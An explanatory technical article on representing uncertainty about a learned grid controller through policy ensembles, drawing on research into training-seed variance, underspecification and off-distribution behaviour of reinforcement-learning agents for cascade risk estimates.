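# Policy ensembles: representing uncertainty about a learned controller in cascade risk estimates

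## What is uncertain about a learned controller

A learned controller is software that operates equipment using a rule produced by machine learning rather than one written by an engineer. In an electricity grid, it might monitor the power on every line and open a circuit breaker when a line is in danger. In a cascading failure, one outage pushes power onto other lines, some of those overload and disconnect too, and the sequence occasionally ends in a blackout. Risk analysts care about the controller because its actions during a cascade change how far the failure spreads. The chance of a large cascade therefore depends on which rule the controller follows.

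The rule is called a *policy*. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and the process that sets the weights is partly random. Repeating the process may produce a different policy that behaves differently in an emergency. A *policy ensemble* represents this uncertainty about the controller as a set of separately obtained policies, each with a probability.

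### A switching agent in a failing grid

The smallest test grid in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) has 39 nodes and 46 transmission lines. Each simulated cascade starts with two lines out of service. Power redistributes itself over the remaining lines, the simulator trips the line with the worst overload, and the cycle repeats until no further line fails. After each outage, the learned controller, usually called an agent in this field, receives the loading of every line, the list of lines still in service and some information on how the grid has split into islands. It can then disconnect one line or do nothing. Disconnecting a healthy line can help because power in a meshed grid spreads over every available path, so removing one path can draw flow away from a line near its limit.

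The agent learns which line to open by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training shifts its weights towards actions that led to more reward. Sami and colleagues chose a reward that falls when customers lose power, when lines fail and when the agent itself opens a line, and rises when the cascade stops. They trained the agent on 400 simulated cascades and tested it on 100 others.

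The *training recipe* consists of the algorithm, the network, the reward, the simulator, the data and the settings. A training run is one execution of the recipe. The recipe does not fix the starting values of the weights, the order in which the cascades appear, or the actions the program tries early on. A random-number generator determines these, and the number that starts the generator is the *seed*. The same recipe with a new seed gives a new policy.

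Depending on its policy, a controller can make cascades smaller or larger than they would be with no control. On the 46-line grid, cascades took out an average of 19.21 lines without control, 16.19 with the best agent, and 23.96 with random line switching. These counts include the lines that the controller opened on purpose.

### Chance and ignorance

Even with a fixed policy, the outcome varies because the faults vary. How much else varies depends on the simulator. In the one that Sami and colleagues use, the most overloaded line always trips, so the two starting outages determine the rest of the cascade if the agent always takes its top-ranked action. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, include more sources of randomness. They randomly draw the starting outages and the levels of load and generation, then trip each overloaded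 line with a probability that increases with the overload. The probability is 0.4 for a line at 120% of its limit and 1 at 150% or more.

Write $p_i$ for the *conditional cascade probability*, the chance that a stated initiating event grows into a failure above a stated size when policy $i$ is in control:

$$p_i = \Pr(\text{failure above the stated size} \mid \text{initiating event, policy } i).$$

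The chance variation inside $p_i$ is *aleatory* uncertainty, which would remain even if an analyst knew the policy perfectly. Doubt about which $i$ applies is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Researchers who evaluate reinforcement learning make much the same distinction. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated trials of one finished policy, though only on video games and simulated control tasks, not on infrastructure.

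Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on how it is modelled. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, leave the choice to the modeller, who should call an uncertainty epistemic if they can foresee reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also describe the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can be either kind depending on the class of models.

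The training seed is hard to classify. On Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, uncertainty about the resulting policy is epistemic for an analyst who could obtain the weights, or wait for the run to finish and test the result. It looks more like aleatory uncertainty for an analyst who has to sign a risk estimate before the run. Policy-ensemble methods treat it as epistemic in both cases. This is a modelling choice, made because a policy, once in service, stays in service through many faults.

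### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators have more specific terms for the epistemic part of uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) is the US guidance that analysts know as NUREG-1855. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model used to work out how initiating events, equipment failures and human errors could combine into an accident, and how often.

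They divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers that go into the risk model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts put a probability distribution on each number and carry it through the calculation. *Model uncertainty* arises when part of the plant can be represented in several ways and there is no consensus on which is right. One of their examples is digital instrumentation and control, whose failures engineers do not fully understand. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Analysts may know about a gap, such as a missing earthquake model, or they may be unaware of it.

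Although a learned policy's weights are numbers, uncertainty about them is closer to model uncertainty than to parameter uncertainty. Nobody estimates a network weight from failure records, and changing the weights can alter which line opens first and everything that happens afterwards, much like replacing one model of the plant with another. Drouin and colleagues concede that the distinction blurs when new parameter values amount to a slightly different model.

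The guidance also describes the method that a policy ensemble relies on, in which the assessment includes several alternative models and gives each a probability for its credibility. This is unusual in nuclear practice. The guidance names two exceptions, one of them a method for earthquake hazard, and says that analysts typically pick one model and then check whether a credible alternative would change the decision. The guidance is about light-water reactors, so applying its headings to a grid controller is an analogy. The analogy seems fair, since the guidance says its principles are expected to carry over to other kinds of facility.

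An ensemble helps least with completeness. A storm that takes out the first two lines might also cut the measurements that feed the switching agent. If the simulator does not include that fault, every policy in the ensemble gets perfect data in every simulated cascade, and adding a hundred more policies does not fix the omission. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the general point that Bayesian model averaging, the standard way to combine models by their probabilities, covers only the models that somebody specified. Drouin and colleagues recommend handling known gaps by extending the model or by using a bounding calculation to show that the missing item could not matter much. They leave unknown gaps to other means, such as safety margins.

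### What the analyst has to work with

The right distribution over policies depends on what the analyst can get hold of. Three cases come up, and they need different treatment.

In the first case, the analyst has the installed agent's weights and can run it. Drouin and colleagues define the base model in a nuclear assessment as one of the "as-built and as-operated" plant, and by that standard the installed weights are part of the plant. Retrained copies are controllers that nobody installed, so the analyst should assign all of the probability to the installed policy and run it through as many cascades as the budget allows.

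Two doubts remain. The first is about the simulator. Zhou and colleagues say that any cascade model has to simplify the physics and the ways in which failures spread, and Sami and colleagues use a linear approximation of the power-flow equations to save computing time and to avoid cases where the full equations fail to converge. The second is about states that no test has reached. A grid of 46 lines has 1,035 possible pairs of starting outages, so the 500 cascades that Sami and colleagues generated for it cover fewer than half of them. Their largest grid has 186 lines, which makes 17,205 pairs and more than a million triples, even without counting changes in demand. Retrained copies can help a little in choosing which states to test. If they disagree in some state, the training recipe evidently does not determine what to do there, which makes it a good state in which to test the installed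 agent.

**The weights are withheld.** An analyst working for a regulator or the operator of a neighbouring grid may know the training recipe from a vendor's documents, or may have only operating logs. One particular policy is in control, but the analyst does not know which. An analyst who knows the recipe can train policies with new seeds and treat them as candidates. If logs are available, the analyst can assign higher probability to candidates that act as the logged controller did. The installed policy also passed an acceptance test, the set of checks an operator requires before deployment, so the analyst can rule out candidates that fail it.

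Even a long log of a controller's actions may leave much of its policy uncertain. Zhou and colleagues recorded what their agent did after simulated outages, and its most frequent action was to do nothing. A long record of doing nothing is consistent with many policies, including ones that differ greatly from each other once lines start to fail.

**The controller does not exist yet.** It may be on order, or the operator may plan to retrain the current one on new data next year. The distribution then has to cover a training run that has not happened, and possibly a training recipe that nobody has chosen. On the 186-line grid, Sami and colleagues trained agents by six recipes. The average cascade ranged from 87.43 lines under the best to 115.84 under the worst, compared with 102.32 with no control, and five of the six agents did worse than no control. An analyst who knows only that a reinforcement-learning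 agent will be used has to allow for that whole range. Sami and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, however, so some of the gap between recipes could be due to the random seed.

Simulating one trained policy is enough only when the analyst has the weights of the deployed controller. The best agent on the 46-line grid had a mean cascade size of 16.19 lines and a standard deviation of 1.77 over the 100 test cascades, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.18. Simulating 10,000 cascades would reduce it to about 0.02, but only for that agent. A second run of the same recipe with a different seed might produce an agent that averages 15 lines, or 18, and the 10,000 simulations would not show this because they all use the agent from the first seed. In the notation above, more simulation of policy 1 makes the estimate of $p_1$ more precise but does not improve the estimate of $p_2$,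 and an analyst without the weights cannot rule out that policy 2 is the one deployed.

### Random policies and distributions over policies

A single policy can itself be random, so it can be confused with an ensemble. Zhou and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state. In some state, for example, the agent might open line 12 with probability 0.7 and do nothing with probability 0.3. A random policy draws a new action at every step, and that randomness is aleatory and belongs inside $p_i$. An ensemble represents a distribution over policies, from which one policy is drawn once and then stays in control.

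*Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) separates mixtures that pick a policy once per episode from mixtures that pick again after one or several steps. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, give the formula for a single draw at the start. If policy $\pi_i$ has probability $\alpha_i$, then a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ has probability

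$$P(\tau) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, P(\tau \mid \pi_i).$$

They point out that a single policy that randomises state by state may be unable to reproduce this, because the actions are no longer independent given the states. An early action is evidence about which policy is acting, and therefore about what that policy will do later.

Averaging the action probabilities of candidate agents can give the wrong cascade probability. Suppose agent A stops a certain cascade by opening line 1 and then line 2, and agent B stops it by opening line 3 and then line 4. The first step of one plan followed by the second step of the other does not stop it. If each agent is equally likely to be the installed one, the cascade probability is zero, because either one stops the cascade. If an analyst instead simulates a controller that averages the two agents' action probabilities at every step, that controller switches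 plans half of the time, and the estimated probability is 0.5.

A random controller that remembered its first move could stick to its plan and avoid the mistake, and one with enough memory can match the ensemble's statistics within any one event. Over several events it no longer matches them, unless its memory carries over from one event to the next. Suppose the installed policy is good ($p = 0.01$) with probability 0.9 and bad ($p = 0.5$) with probability 0.1. The average cascade probability is then 0.059. If a controller picks between the two policies afresh at each event, the probability that two separate events both cascade is 0.059², or about 0.0035. If one unknown policy is in control throughout, that probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025, which is about seven times as high.

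An operator should also draw different conclusions from a first cascade in the two cases. Under the controller that picks afresh, the probability of a cascade in the next event is still 0.059. Under a fixed but unknown policy, it rises to about 0.43, because the first cascade is strong evidence that the bad policy is in service. Retraining with a new seed would then return it to 0.059, provided the recipe still produces bad policies one time in ten.

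## How much behaviour changes from one training run to the next

Researchers measure the effect of the seed by running the same training recipe many times and comparing the finished policies. They have done this with simulated robots, mazes, a toy taxi, image classifiers and a real robot arm. None of the experiments below used a power grid or other infrastructure, so their numbers do not transfer to a grid controller, although the causes of those results may.

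How much behaviour varies between training runs depends heavily on the test conditions. Under training conditions, only some recipes give almost the same score on every run. In *off-distribution states*, situations unlike those in training, policies that act identically in every ordinary test can do opposite things.

### Differences in score

Reinforcement-learning papers often used to average fewer than five training runs, and some reported only the best few. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading this could be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They did ten training runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group.

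Both groups came from the same recipe, but their averages differed so much that a t-test rejected the hypothesis that they came from the same distribution (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). A researcher who had labelled one group "old method" and the other "new method" could have reported an improvement where there was none.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the p-value is valid only if the split was chosen before anyone looked at the scores. But other experiments in the same paper, with five runs each, also found wide spreads for some combinations of algorithm and task. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for the average *return* (the total reward that a policy collects in an episode) ran from 1,920 to 4,165 under the algorithm PPO. Under TRPO, the algorithm from the ten-run experiment, the interval for a one-legged hopping robot ran only from 2,854 to 3,076. There is no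 general figure for how much a seed matters, so an analyst has to measure it for the training recipe being used.

### Differences in action

Two policies can earn the same return in different ways, and a risk analyst cares about the way. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared actions as well as returns. They define the behavioural consistency of a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ as

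$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)},\,\pi^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{A}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{(j)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]\Big].$$

Variation between training runs can be estimated by training several policies with different seeds and comparing them in pairs. For a given state $s$, a divergence $D$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. $\mathcal{V}$ is the average of this divergence over pairs and over states drawn from $\mu$, the mix of states that the trained policies visit when they run. A larger $\mathcal{V}$ means less consistency between runs, and zero means that all runs act alike.

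For $D$ they used a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and has no upper limit. They ran two algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a robot walk, with ten seeds per task. Both algorithms earned high returns, but the divergences between runs were very large. On the cheetah task, three policies trained in the same way set off differently: one started with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

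KL divergence can exaggerate a small difference between policies. If two policies draw a motor command from normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that are $\delta$ apart, the divergence is $\delta^2 / (2\sigma^2)$. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is 0.5 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 when $\sigma = 0.01$, so policies with very little randomness can have a large divergence even when their commands are close. Hussing and colleagues checked for this by also measuring the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps. When they reduced the divergence, this distance also dropped a lot, so the measured inconsistency was at least partly a real difference in behaviour.

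Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED) reduced the variation in behaviour between training runs. Each run learns its own estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and two runs end up with somewhat different estimates. In the type of algorithm studied, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy favours the action with the highest estimate.

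Suppose the estimated values of opening a line and waiting are 1.0 and 0.8 in run 1, and the reverse in run 2. At a temperature of 0.05, run 1's policy opens the line with probability 0.98 and run 2's with probability 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the two policies behave almost alike, but each takes the action with the lower estimated value 45% of the time.

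Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the temperature in a state is at least

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\max_a \left| Q^{(1)}(s,a) - Q^{(2)}(s,a) \right|}{\kappa},$$

then the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is at most $2\kappa$. The formula needs the estimates from both runs, and a real training run has only its own. QED gets around this by using two estimates that many algorithms already train side by side within one run. Where the two disagree, QED raises the temperature, and it lowers the temperature again as they converge. This works only if disagreement inside a run is a fair guide to disagreement between runs. Across the 18 tasks the two were strongly related ($R^2 = 0.77$).

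QED cut the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen setting the returns did not fall. Stricter settings reduced performance, by roughly 5% for one of the two algorithms and more than 10% for the other at the lowest divergence. They also made training longer, because the policy has to keep exploring until its estimates agree. On tasks with many joints to control, the trade-off was worse, and the divergence often stayed above 1, a threshold that Hussing and colleagues consider important for keeping behaviour similar over many steps.

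If a vendor trained a controller this way, an ensemble of retrained copies would probably vary less in ordinary operation. This may not hold in emergencies, since $\mathcal{V}$ averages only over states that the policies visit. Hussing and colleagues point out that a policy may be consistent along its usual path and highly variable away from it. If emergencies take up one step in a million, policies that disagree completely during them can still have a $\mathcal{V}$ close to zero.

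### Separating the seed from test noise

A trained policy's score varies from one test to the next, so some of the apparent difference between seeds is noise in the test. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured both sources of variation on a low-cost robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. The policies learned by imitation, in which a network copies a human operator's recorded movements and receives no reward. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, with up to four seeds for each type and amount of data. All seeds at a given amount saw the same demonstrations.

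Each test block had ten attempts, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. In twelve cases Cowling ran the same trained policy through two blocks. The two scores differed by 2.0 successes out of ten on average, which is close to what chance alone would produce, since two sets of ten fair coin flips differ by about 1.8 heads on average. Two blocks have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

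Allowing for that noise, two of the four types showed seed differences. Four seeds of SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of ten after training on 50 demonstrations. Much of the variation came from whether the arm moved at all. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved, and some seeds apparently learned to stay still. After training on 200 demonstrations, the four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten attempts. Once the arm started moving, the four seeds succeeded about equally often.

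Diffusion Policy was the other type with seed differences. At 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 out of 10, while another scored 0 in each of two blocks. Cowling made about twenty such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, but this difference is strong enough (p < 0.001) to remain significant after a correction. But some of Diffusion Policy's variation was not due to the seed. At 200 demonstrations, the same trained policy scored 7 out of 10 on one day and 2 out of 10 six days later.

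For the other two types, ACT and π0.5, scores varied between seeds only slightly more than chance would produce. The seed may still affect them, because with ten attempts per seed Cowling could detect only very large effects, such as the gap between 3 and 9 successes. There is no obvious rule for which recipes are stable. ACT, which is trained from scratch, and π0.5, a large pretrained model, both looked stable, but SmolVLA, which is also pretrained, did not.

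### When the seed matters little

In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) report the lowest seed variance in this group of studies. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed store of recorded experience. Their tasks were two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot and two tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. They trained four algorithms at 64 combinations of settings, with five seeds for each combination, and calculated the variance of the success rate across the seeds.

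Averaged over the settings, the variance in success rate between seeds was 0.001 to 0.006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 to 8 percentage points. The choice of settings had a much larger effect. On the smaller maze, one algorithm reached a success rate of 0.70 at its best settings but averaged only 0.34 across all 64 combinations. An ensemble that varies only the seed could therefore miss most of the uncertainty about a controller that hasn't been built yet.

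The design of the experiment explains some of the low seed variance. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and began each new phase by restarting every run from the same partly trained network. In the last phase, the five seeds differed only in the order of the data and in the practice goals that the program picked. The reported variance therefore built up over only the last quarter of training, and it is little guide to how much five networks would differ if they started from different random weights.

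The average also includes many settings at which the policy nearly always failed, and a success rate near zero cannot vary much. On one of the arm tasks, one algorithm's average success rate was 0.07. For two of the four algorithms, the more successful settings often had higher seed variance.

Still, the shared starting point is realistic for some controllers. An operator who retrains a controller on new data each year may well start from last year's weights. Successive versions then share most of their training history, so they probably differ less than versions trained from scratch.

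### Taxis that run out of training

All the results so far concern policies tested on the task they were trained for, or one close to it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compared policies on their training task and then on a longer version of it. In their small simulated town, a taxi has to pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of every random event is known. A program called a model checker can therefore follow every possible course of events under a given policy and calculate the exact probability of success, which eliminates test noise.

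Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy these actions, changing only the seed. Of the 100 resulting policies, 82 took the same action in every state they could reach and completed all five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 fell into nine groups that each behaved differently. All 18 failed at least some of the time, and the worst never completed five jobs.

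Next, they took five of the 82 identical policies and increased the number of jobs. The probabilities of completing every job were:

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policies 1 and 3 always fail, although an optimal policy completes even ten jobs with probability 1. One likely reason for the failures is that the network's ten inputs include the number of completed jobs. During a sixth or seventh job, that input takes values for which the training data contained no examples with a passenger to deliver, so the network's behaviour depends heavily on the seed.

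At seven jobs, the average success probability over the five policies is 0.423, which is not close to that of any single policy. Most of the uncertainty about whether the taxi will finish comes from not knowing which policy is driving it. An analyst who simulated only policy 2 would have estimated the probability of failure as zero.

The five policies in the table are not a random sample of the 82. Gross and colleagues were studying the *Rashomon effect*, Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different inputs. They extended the idea to policies that behave identically but differ internally, and looked for the differences by ranking the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. Fuel came second for some policies, and the taxi's position did for others. The five policies all have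 different rankings. The table is therefore good evidence that policies that behave identically in one setting can behave differently in another, but it does not show what share of the 82 would fail at seven jobs. The policies also learned by copying an expert, and training by trial and error might give a different spread of behaviour.

Gross and colleagues also had the five policies vote on each action, and the resulting taxi completed seven jobs with probability 1. They call the voting policies an ensemble, but the vote creates a new, known controller and doesn't represent uncertainty about which policy the taxi uses. If the real taxi uses one unknown policy out of the five, its probability of completing all seven jobs is 0.423, and an analyst who simulated the vote would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

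### Maze agents with different goals

The taxi policies stopped working outside training conditions, but a policy can also keep working well towards a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, the agents generally went to the gem, which matched the colour of their old goal but not its shape.

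Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this preference was a property of the training procedure or of the individual agent. They shrank the maze, which cut the time for one training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. The seed set both the agent's initial weights and the mazes it trained in.

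Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line. With a red line and a yellow gem in the maze, most of these agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and a few had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many went to the green line, while others still went to the yellow gem. Most agents in both groups were as competent as before. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach an object in these mazes, compared with about 96 for an agent that moves at random.

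The agents behave differently because they rely on different colour channels. A computer stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. During training, an agent can find a yellow line equally well through the red or green channel. Which one it uses is arbitrary and makes no difference until the colours change. An agent that relies on red then gets little or no signal from a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects, and many of those agents chose the line.

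To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly between the two colours. Their preference in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and nobody worked out what it had learned.

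In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line. The line is visible in all three channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another agent did worse than random movement whenever both objects were lines of a single primary colour.

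Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched the results for unusual agents after the tests were over, and a search through 512 agents and 11 tests will usually turn up something unique. "1 in 512" should therefore not be read as the rate of dangerous policies, even for this recipe. Agent 439's behaviour persisted over 1,000 mazes, however, so it is not a fluke of testing. Someone who had trained ten agents, or even fifty, would most likely never have seen one like it.

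The training recipe also influences off-distribution behaviour, in partly predictable ways. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents, each with a different recipe. Some learned to reach one kind of object, and others learned one kind and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never encountered together. The choices were fairly coherent. They gave every object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

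That last finding matters to operators who retrain a controller on new data, because the retrained policy may keep behaviours from its earlier training that no longer serve a purpose. Brown and Young trained only one agent per recipe, so we cannot tell from their data how many of the preferences would have changed with another seed.

### Underspecification

The taxi and maze results have a common cause, *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. If these models behave differently on other kinds of data, incidental choices such as the seed, rather than the training data, determine which behaviour the recipe produces.

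They explain the idea with a model of an epidemic. In this model an infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and recovers after $D$ days on average. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at the rate

$$r = \beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Data from the early weeks determine $r$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $r$ is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days and when $\beta = 0.7$ per day and $D = 2$ days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value of $D$, which plays the same role as the initial weights of a neural network.

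A grid agent could face the same ambiguity. Suppose the number of failed lines and the worst overload rise together in every training cascade. An agent could learn to act on either signal and earn the same reward. A storm that takes out many lightly loaded lines could raise the number of failures without causing a severe overload, and agents trained with different seeds might then respond differently.

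To detect underspecification in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times with small changes, such as a new seed. They check that the resulting models score about the same on the ordinary test, then run *stress tests* on inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. The copies were right 75.9% of the time on the usual test images, give or take 0.11 percentage points, but their performance varied much more on images from other distributions.

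D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simpler network more exactly. Its first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, so each seed gives a different first layer. In the limit of a very large network and dataset, networks with different seeds have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data. For any one seed, however, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled that network's error but had very little effect on networks with other seeds. The error on ordinary data therefore could not show which shifts a particular network was vulnerable to.

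D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. They mention skin-cancer classifiers that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. Any model that does well on such data will tend to use the marks, so retraining with a new seed gives the same fault. Repeated training can therefore reveal underspecification, because the runs disagree, but not a structural fault that all the runs share.

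### What equal test scores establish

If two retrained policies score equally on a long enough test, they perform about equally well on average in situations like those in the test. The acceptance test can also remove bad policies. For example, requiring five completed jobs would have rejected the 18 faulty taxis.

A short test does not establish that two policies succeed equally often. On Cowling's robot arm, two policies that each succeed in 5 out of 10 trials could easily have true success rates of 35% and 65%.

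Simple arithmetic shows why a long test may still not help with emergencies. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test situations are emergencies, and that policy $i$ succeeds in a fraction $a_i$ of the ordinary situations and a fraction $b_i$ of the emergencies. Its expected test score is

$$S_i = (1 - \varepsilon)\,a_i + \varepsilon\, b_i.$$

If two policies are equally good in ordinary situations, their scores differ by $\varepsilon\,|b_1 - b_2|$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. With one emergency per thousand situations, a policy that handles every emergency scores only 0.1 percentage points more than one that handles none. If both succeed in about 95% of ordinary situations, a test of 10,000 situations has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points for each policy, so the difference is too small for the test to detect reliably. The cascade probability $p_i$ is conditional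 on an initiating event, so it depends on $b_i$, and the score gives almost no information about $b_i$.

Testing only on emergencies sets $\varepsilon$ to 1, which solves this part of the problem. Sami and colleagues tested their grid agents this way, but only on cascades that began with two outages. Cascades that begin with three outages, or with faulty measurements, are off-distribution for these agents, and two agents with equal scores may behave differently in them.

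Even a perfect test on one task can miss differences that appear on another. The model checker compared the 82 taxi policies in every state they could reach on the five-job task and found no difference. Further testing on five jobs could not have separated policy 2 from policy 3, but adding two more jobs separated them completely.

An operator also can't count on the best test score to identify the policy that will do best elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. They varied which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each model used, rather than the seed. All 1,000 performed about equally well on people similar to those in the training data, who were mostly British. On people from other backgrounds, performance varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The model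 that used the standard choice of markers did slightly better than the others on the British test data, but no better on people from other backgrounds.

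## Building an ensemble from repeated training

An analyst who cannot get the deployed controller's weights can train substitutes by repeating what the developer did, as far as the analyst knows it, and letting everything else vary. Each trained policy is then one candidate for what the controller might be. The procedure combines practices from machine learning and statistics, and the supporting experiments used games, robots, images and molecules, not infrastructure.

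1. List the known parts of the deployed controller's training recipe, such as the algorithm or the reward, and list the unknown parts too.
2. Hold the known parts fixed.
3. Choose a probability distribution for each unknown part. For the seed, this just means a new random number for every run. For a setting, it might be a range around the software's default.
4. For each run, draw a value for every unknown part and train a policy.
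5. Put every policy through the operator's acceptance test and discard the ones that fail.
6. Give the survivors weights that add up to 1.
7. Freeze the survivors. Stop all learning, and store the networks with the software versions that they need.

Each policy has to be fixed before the cascade simulations begin, because a policy that kept learning during them would have no single cascade probability. The weights in step 6 also have to be final before any cascade results come in. An analyst who later drops a policy because its cascade probability looks implausible may discard the uncertainty that the ensemble is meant to measure.

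Redrawing every unknown part in step 4 shows the total spread but not its cause. To find the cause, the analyst has to change one part while holding the others fixed.

### Selection before deployment

The acceptance test belongs in the procedure because developers do not deploy a random training run. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for putting a peg into a hole learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again. This worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and was likely to fail on a real robot. The developers therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to their actions, and kept the policy that succeeded most often. An ensemble that gave every seed equal weight would include peg-dropping policies that the developers would have rejected.

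Picking the best of several runs is a stricter filter than a pass mark, and an analyst can imitate it with weights. Suppose the developer trained $n$ policies and kept the best one, and the analyst has trained $N$. The analyst ranks these on the developer's measure, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best. The policy with rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w_r = \binom{r-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n},$$

which is the probability that it would be the best in a random group of $n$. For $N = 20$ and $n = 5$, the top policy gets 0.25, the next one 0.20, and the bottom ten together less than 0.02. To use this formula, the analyst has to know how many policies the developer trained and how the developer compared them.

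A short acceptance test adds noise to the ensemble. If the operator requires 8 successes in 10 trials, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93, and one that succeeds 70% of the time passes with probability 0.38. An analyst who runs the test once on each candidate keeps or discards the 70% policy largely by luck. The analyst can reduce this noise by estimating each candidate's success rate from many trials and weighting the candidate by its probability of passing the operator's test.

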